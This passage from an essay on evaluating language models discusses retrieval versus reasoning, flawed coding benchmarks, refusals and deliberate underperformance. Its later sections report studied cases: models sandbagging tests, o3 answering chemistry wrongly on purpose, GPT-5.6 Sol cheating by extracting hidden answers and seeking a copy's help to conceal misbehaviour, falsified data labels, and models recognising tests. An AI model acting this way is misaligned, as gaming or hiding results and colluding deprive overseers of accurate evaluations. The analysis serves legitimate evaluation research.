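OpenAI has since made much larger claims. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that they include a claimed proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors.

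A Lean proof establishes that a conclusion follows from the stated assumptions. Mathematicians still have to check that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim, and whether the result is new and interesting. For manuscripts without such a proof, there is so far little evidence of correctness beyond the company's own claims. The model's success rate is also hard to judge, because a published collection leaves out failed attempts. A few hundred correct results would imply a much higher success rate if the model had tried 1,000 problems than if it had tried a million.

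### Retrieval and invention

In a podcast interview that Xataka reports in Spanish, LeCun said that using a language model may seem like having someone with a doctorate beside you, but the model is really a system with a gigantic memory and ability to retrieve. He said it does not invent new solutions.

Language models can give answers that were not in their training data. He and colleagues used shuffles of up to 128 moves, with 60 possibilities for each move, which makes more than 10²²⁷ different lists of moves. No training set could contain more than a tiny fraction of them, yet small transformers with a chain of thought solved new ones every time. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. No one could find a published solution to problem 728 that a model could have retrieved.

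LeCun could instead mean that models recombine known methods. That claim is harder to refute, and the proof of problem 728 fits it well because it closely resembled earlier work. But people also solve most problems by recombining known methods, including most of those in mathematical journals, so if recombination counts as retrieval, most human problem-solving does too. A lawyer who applies an old principle to a new kind of contract, for example, has reasoned flexibly without inventing a principle.

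A more demanding version of the claim is that models do not come up with new concepts that open a field, as Newton did with universal gravitation. None of the results above refutes it. Vafa and colleagues' transformer, which predicted orbits without finding the law behind them, is an example of what LeCun means. However, almost no human researcher meets this standard either, so it cannot distinguish language models from ordinary human reasoning.

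LeCun's description does fit some failures. The models that subtracted the small kiwis had retrieved a familiar pattern and applied it where it did not belong. When GPT-5 found old papers on Erdős problems, the search was valuable, but the claim that the model had made a discovery was wrong. Whether a model retrieves an answer or works one out depends on the task and the model.

### Judgement and open-ended research

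Models are much less reliable when nobody has defined the problem in advance. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but in both case studies the researchers who had done the original work rejected the results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one case study with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

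Two cases are a small sample, and authors may favour their own approach to a question. The agents also used models that were no longer the strongest by the autumn. Still, the contrast between good engineering and an unacceptable result matches what OpenAI has reported about its own systems. In September 2026, the company said it had an automated research intern that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still choose the research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to step in.

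Claude 3.7 Sonnet also showed uneven judgement on Apple's puzzles. On easy puzzles, it often found the correct solution early but kept exploring wrong ones. On harder puzzles, it often stuck with an early mistake and used up its remaining tokens on it. A person who is good at puzzles can usually tell when to stop and when to start again. In the Tower of Hanoi, a model can at least check its moves against the rules.

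Research has fewer such checks. Someone has to decide whether a question is worth asking, whether a surprising result is a discovery or a bug in the program, and how much evidence is enough. Developers train reasoning models largely on problems whose answers a program can grade, so the models get much practice at finding proofs and fixing code but little at making these decisions. That may explain why a company can publish hundreds of mathematical manuscripts by a model in the same year that agents fail to answer two research questions well enough to satisfy the people who posed them.

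## Inability, untapped ability and deliberate underperformance

A failed test doesn't prove that a language model lacks an ability, although critics often treat it as proof. The model may lack the ability, but it may instead not have been given suitable instructions or tools, the test may be faulty, training may have taught the model to refuse, or the model may be holding back to avoid the consequences of a good result. Researchers can often tell these explanations apart by changing the test and checking whether the score changes.

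| Reason for the failure | Observation that supports it |
|---|---|
| The model lacks the ability | It still fails after changes of wording, more time, suitable tools and further training, on problems that a qualified person can solve |
| Prompting or tools did not bring the ability out | The same weights succeed with clearer instructions, a few examples, a calculator or more tokens |
| The test is faulty | Experts find that the marking rejects correct answers, or they cannot pass the test themselves |
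| Training taught the model to refuse or disclaim | It declines or hedges on certain topics, however easy the question, and a version without that training answers |
| The model holds back because of the consequences | Its score falls when a good result would lead to something it has reason to avoid, although the questions are no harder |

Suppose a model gets 40 out of 100 chemistry problems right. With a calculator and more time it gets 70, so 30 of its 60 failures were due to untapped ability. Experts then find mistakes in the answer key for 10 of the remaining 30 problems, and the model had declined to answer another 5. That leaves 15 problems that it may be unable to solve, unless it failed them on purpose.

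Further training is one of the strongest of these checks. If a few dozen examples sharply raise a model's chemistry score, the model already had most of the ability, because so few examples cannot teach chemistry. But the improvement doesn't show whether poor prompting, refusals or deliberate underperformance had hidden that ability.

Nobody can try every prompt and tool, so OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a document about the model's testing and safety, describes the model's scores as a lower bound on what it can do. This is a fair warning, but each serious attempt that fails to bring out an ability makes it less likely that the model has it.

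### Tests designed for people

Researchers know that a good test score does not prove ability, since a student can cheat. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers are rarely as cautious about a language model's bad scores. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the bias of assuming that a failure shows inability when something else lowered the score, as nerves can in an exam.

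Some tests require a skill other than the one being measured. A researcher can test a model's grammar by asking whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is better English, with instructions to reply 1 or 2. She can also check which sentence the model assigns a higher probability to. Models often do better with the second method, which doesn't require an explicit judgement about language. Lampinen's comparison of people and Chinchilla had a similar problem, because at first only the people received instructions.

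A model may also fail a test because it is allowed too little computation. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat an internal step many times before it answers. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars to make lamps, "but had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". After a few repetitions the model preferred "jars", but after more it preferred the correct answer, "glow sticks". Its weights did not change, so the first answer was poor evidence that it could not solve the problem.

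In other cases, one process inside a network interferes with another. Small transformers trained to add numbers on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2, can develop a general method and still get new sums wrong, because answers they memorised earlier continue to affect the output until further training removes them.

It can be hard to decide which skills are extra. In one disputed test, models had to complete analogies such as "A B C becomes A B E, so what does M N O become?" They did about as well as people or better, but their scores fell when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Some researchers concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Others replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting positions, which models do badly without a tool. Millière and Rathkopf think this could explain the lower scores. Even then, the weakness would be in counting rather than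 analogy, and someone who needs both skills at once would be no better off.

The other bias they describe, mechanistic chauvinism, is to dismiss a model's success because the model used a method that people don't. An example would be dismissing Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition because it does not follow the school method. By their standard, a method that works for new sums would pass even if it is strange, unlike a table of memorised answers.

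One objection is that tests have to start from human abilities because people are the only undisputed example of thinking in language. Millière and Rathkopf accept people as a starting point but deny that a system must work as people do to have an ability. Their argument could still be used to explain away any failure, unless its defenders show that the supposed extra demand lowers the score and is separate from the ability in question. The grammar example meets both conditions.

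### When the marking is wrong

Some tests reject correct answers, as when Apple gave models no credit on river-crossing puzzles that had no solution. A more important case is SWE-bench Verified, which for more than a year was a standard measure of how well models write software. It has 500 problems from real open-source projects. For each one, a model receives a description of a fault and the unfixed code, and has to write a repair that hidden tests then check.

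According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. To find out whether the models or the test had reached a limit, OpenAI examined 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem. They found that at least 82 of the problems (59.4 per cent) had serious faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for a perfect programmer.

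In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the hidden tests required details that a correct repair did not need. One test required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description did not mention, so a programmer who fixed the fault with a function of any other name would fail. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests covered behaviour that the description did not ask for. For example, one description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also covered two others that the original programmer had fixed at the same time.

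The 59.4 per cent applies only to problems that o3 had trouble with, so the share of faulty problems in the whole set may be much lower. But the 82 faulty problems are still 16.4 per cent of the 500. If no model could pass them fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6 per cent, only 2.7 points above the best score at the time. Much of the apparent plateau may therefore have come from flaws in the test.

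OpenAI has an interest in blaming tests for its models' failures, but its audit also found errors that made its own and other companies' models look better than they were.

### Errors that flatter models

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a setting with a particular name, which the problem description did not clearly ask for. In its chain of thought, the model recalled the name and roughly which software version had introduced it. It passed this unfair test because it had seen information about the answer in training, which researchers call contamination.

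To check how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem in the set. All three could reproduce parts of the original repairs or problem descriptions in some cases. Gemini could give details of both from only a problem's identification code. The benchmark therefore lowered models' scores by rejecting correct repairs and raised them by rewarding memory, and the total score doesn't show how far these errors cancelled out.

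OpenAI stopped reporting the results and recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro. The leading models' pass rate on that test rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the 731 public problems are broken. Some have tests that reject correct work, while others have tests so incomplete that an unfinished repair can pass. The engineers who reviewed the problems judged incomplete tests to be the main fault in 9.4 per cent of them. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories.

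A model that takes a shortcut may still have the ability the test is meant to measure. Anthropic found this when it rechecked Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. In one setup, the model had solved 11 problems in ways the test's designers did not intend. When Anthropic blocked the leaked answers and reran those problems, the model still solved eight. Its overall score fell only from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent.

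Shortcuts made a much greater difference when METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It counts a success as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test or used a forbidden strategy. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

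| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour was the same in each case. Counting cheating as failure probably underestimates Sol, which might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits Sol with software work it didn't do. Leaving out attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR considers none of the three estimates robust, and believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

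### Refusals, disclaimers and hidden restrictions

Developers train models to refuse some requests, and a marking program normally counts a refusal as a wrong answer. OpenAI tested Astra on 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Astra answered 63.3 per cent correctly, compared with 80 per cent for the experts. When OpenAI counted every refusal and deliberately incomplete answer as correct, Astra's score was 90 per cent.

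Astra answered 38 questions correctly and 6 incorrectly, and withheld answers to 16. It would have matched the experts if it had answered at least 10 of those 16 correctly. If it had been as accurate on them as on the questions it answered, it would have scored about 86 per cent. The lower figure therefore measures how Astra behaves towards users and is a poor guide to what it can answer.

Refusals do not explain every low score. On another laboratory test, on correcting mistakes in published procedures, Astra scored 41.4 per cent. Counting refusals as correct raises the score to 45.4 per cent, still below OpenAI's expert threshold of 54 per cent. The remaining gap must have another cause, such as a lack of ability, poor elicitation or faulty questions.

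Disclaimers cause a similar problem in debates about understanding. A chatbot may write that, as an AI, it does not really understand poetry, but a developer could train the same network to claim the opposite. To find out what it can do with a poem, researchers have to ask it about the poem and check the answers.

A developer can also make a model less useful without any visible refusal. According to the *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic limits how effectively Claude helps develop leading language models, and users cannot see when this restriction applies. An outside researcher who tested Claude on such work could easily mistake the restriction for inability. Comparing Claude with an unrestricted version would reveal the difference, but only Anthropic can provide that version.

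### Deliberate underperformance

A model deliberately underperforms when it does worse on a test than it could because of the consequences the result would have. Researchers usually call this sandbagging. Ordinary mistakes and open refusals do not count. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) defines sandbagging as strategic underperformance on an evaluation, and notes that developers may also have reasons to want low scores. For example, a company might prefer a low score on a test of dangerous abilities if a high one would delay its product.

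Models can deliberately underperform when told to. Van der Weij and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, both since replaced, could do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge while keeping their scores on harmless ones. OpenAI reports the same basic ability in recent models. When it told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, both models' scores fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. But on a set of programming tasks, Sol did not underperform even when told to.

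These experiments show that a test score can be misleading, but they provide little evidence about how often models underperform without being asked to. A model that gives wrong answers on request is following an instruction, as it does when it plays a character in a story.

Stronger evidence comes from tests that give a model a reason to do badly without telling it to. In December 2024, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that three of six models did worse at arithmetic when they had reason to think a high score would have unwelcome consequences. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo described a similar case, in which o3 deliberately answered some chemistry questions wrongly. The researchers set up these situations to see whether such behaviour was possible, so the results don't show how common it is in ordinary use.

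There is much less evidence that models deliberately underperform without being prompted. GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026, reportedly did so occasionally on some tests, including biology questions, without explicit instruction. However, Anthropic found no instances when it monitored the use of Claude Opus 5 inside the company. OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra research tasks in AI safety and found no unprompted sabotage.

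Apollo did find that models falsified data labels in a simulated study of AI welfare. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. When the instructions explained that inaccurate data would harm welfare, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. Falsifying data differs from hiding an ability, but it shows that a model can spoil its work without being told to.

The failure to find more cases is only moderately reassuring, because a wrong answer given on purpose can look exactly like an honest mistake. OpenAI says it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform in secret.

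Deliberate underperformance is easier to detect when it is crude. On a test with four possible answers per question, someone who knows nothing should get about a quarter right by guessing. With 60 questions, the chance of guessing three or fewer correctly is about one in 20,000, so a score that low suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. Psychologists use similar tests on people suspected of faking memory loss. A score of 68.9 per cent is not suspicious in this way, because a less able but honest model could get the same result.

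### Recognising a test

A model can underperform because of a test's consequences only if it has some idea that its answers affect them. Models now often write in their chain of thought that they may be in a test. Apollo found this in 41.1 per cent of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 at the same setting, and in 50.6 per cent at Astra's highest setting. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 does this significantly more than the company's earlier models.

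These rates depend heavily on the situation. Apollo's scenarios were designed to tempt the model into misbehaviour and can look artificial. OpenAI had Astra continue more than 54,000 real programming tasks from its own staff, with a program simulating the tools. Astra's reasoning showed such awareness in only 9.6 per cent of cases, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol and 0.76 per cent for the original work, which several models had done.

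A model that recognises a test may check its work more carefully or behave better than it would for an ordinary user, much as students usually try harder in an exam. Apollo therefore thinks that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests of Astra provide little evidence about how well the model would behave elsewhere. Recognising a test would make a model seem less able only if the model also had a reason to do badly.

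The measurements are also incomplete, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, or write that a real situation is simulated. In earlier security incidents, models from companies other than OpenAI wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before they broke the rules. The UK AI Security Institute noticed that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, but the institute could not yet tell how much this affected Astra's behaviour.

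### Whether present limits are an act

Van der Weij and colleagues, OpenAI and METR do not claim that current models are mostly faking their weaknesses in reasoning, learning or understanding, although these findings suggest the more radical idea that models only appear limited because they are pretending. Van der Weij and colleagues argue only that tests are less trustworthy because models can deliberately underperform on them. OpenAI adds that it might fail to notice such underperformance. METR worries that if future models show far fewer faults, they may have learned to evade detection. It infers from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol's abilities in software and research are not far beyond those of other leading models.

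Deliberate underperformance can affect only a model's behaviour. A model could waste energy by writing a longer answer than necessary, but it could not fake the chip's energy use, which engineers measure with instruments. The amount of energy and data used in training depends on how people built the model, and the company decides whether the weights change after deployment. So even if a model were hiding strong reasoning ability, this would not affect the arguments about energy and continual learning.

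Deliberate underperformance can explain a failure of behaviour only if the model has a motive. A model might have one on a test of dangerous abilities, where a high score can lead to restrictions. It is much harder to see why a model would pretend to lose track of swapped variables or deliberately misapply a formula in environmental science. Developers also reward models for solving problems during training, which should give the models a habit of scoring well. Sol's cheating in METR's tests, where it broke rules to get higher scores, fits this habit.

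A model that was underperforming deliberately would also have to do so consistently. Companies run the same model in thousands of separate sessions, most with no record of the others, and researchers repeat tests with different wording. Copies with the same weights might all adopt the same strategy, but they would have to choose believable mistakes every time. In StateBench, small transformers trained from scratch had trouble with long sequences, as the commercial models did, although nothing in their training could have taught them that tests have consequences. A shared difficulty with long sequences explains these results far more simply than separate decisions to fail.

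Finally, the explanation has to rule out some possible results. If every success shows an ability and every failure shows that the model is hiding one, no result could count against the claim, and it predicts nothing about the next test. METR's worry about well-behaved future models could have the same problem, because visible faults reassure METR and their absence might alarm it. But METR gives specific reasons for its concern, including Sol's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. It also says that deep access to the company's internal systems would provide useful evidence.

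A specific claim of deliberate underperformance can be tested in a similar way. If someone suspected a model of failing long shuffles on purpose, researchers could give it the same shuffles with different consequences for success, train it briefly on correct solutions, and use probes like those in the Othello experiments to look for the right order in its internal numbers. If the model held the right order while it wrote a wrong one, that would support the suspicion, though interference between processes could produce the same pattern. If the score did not depend on the consequences, brief training did not help and the probes found nothing, inability would be the better explanation.
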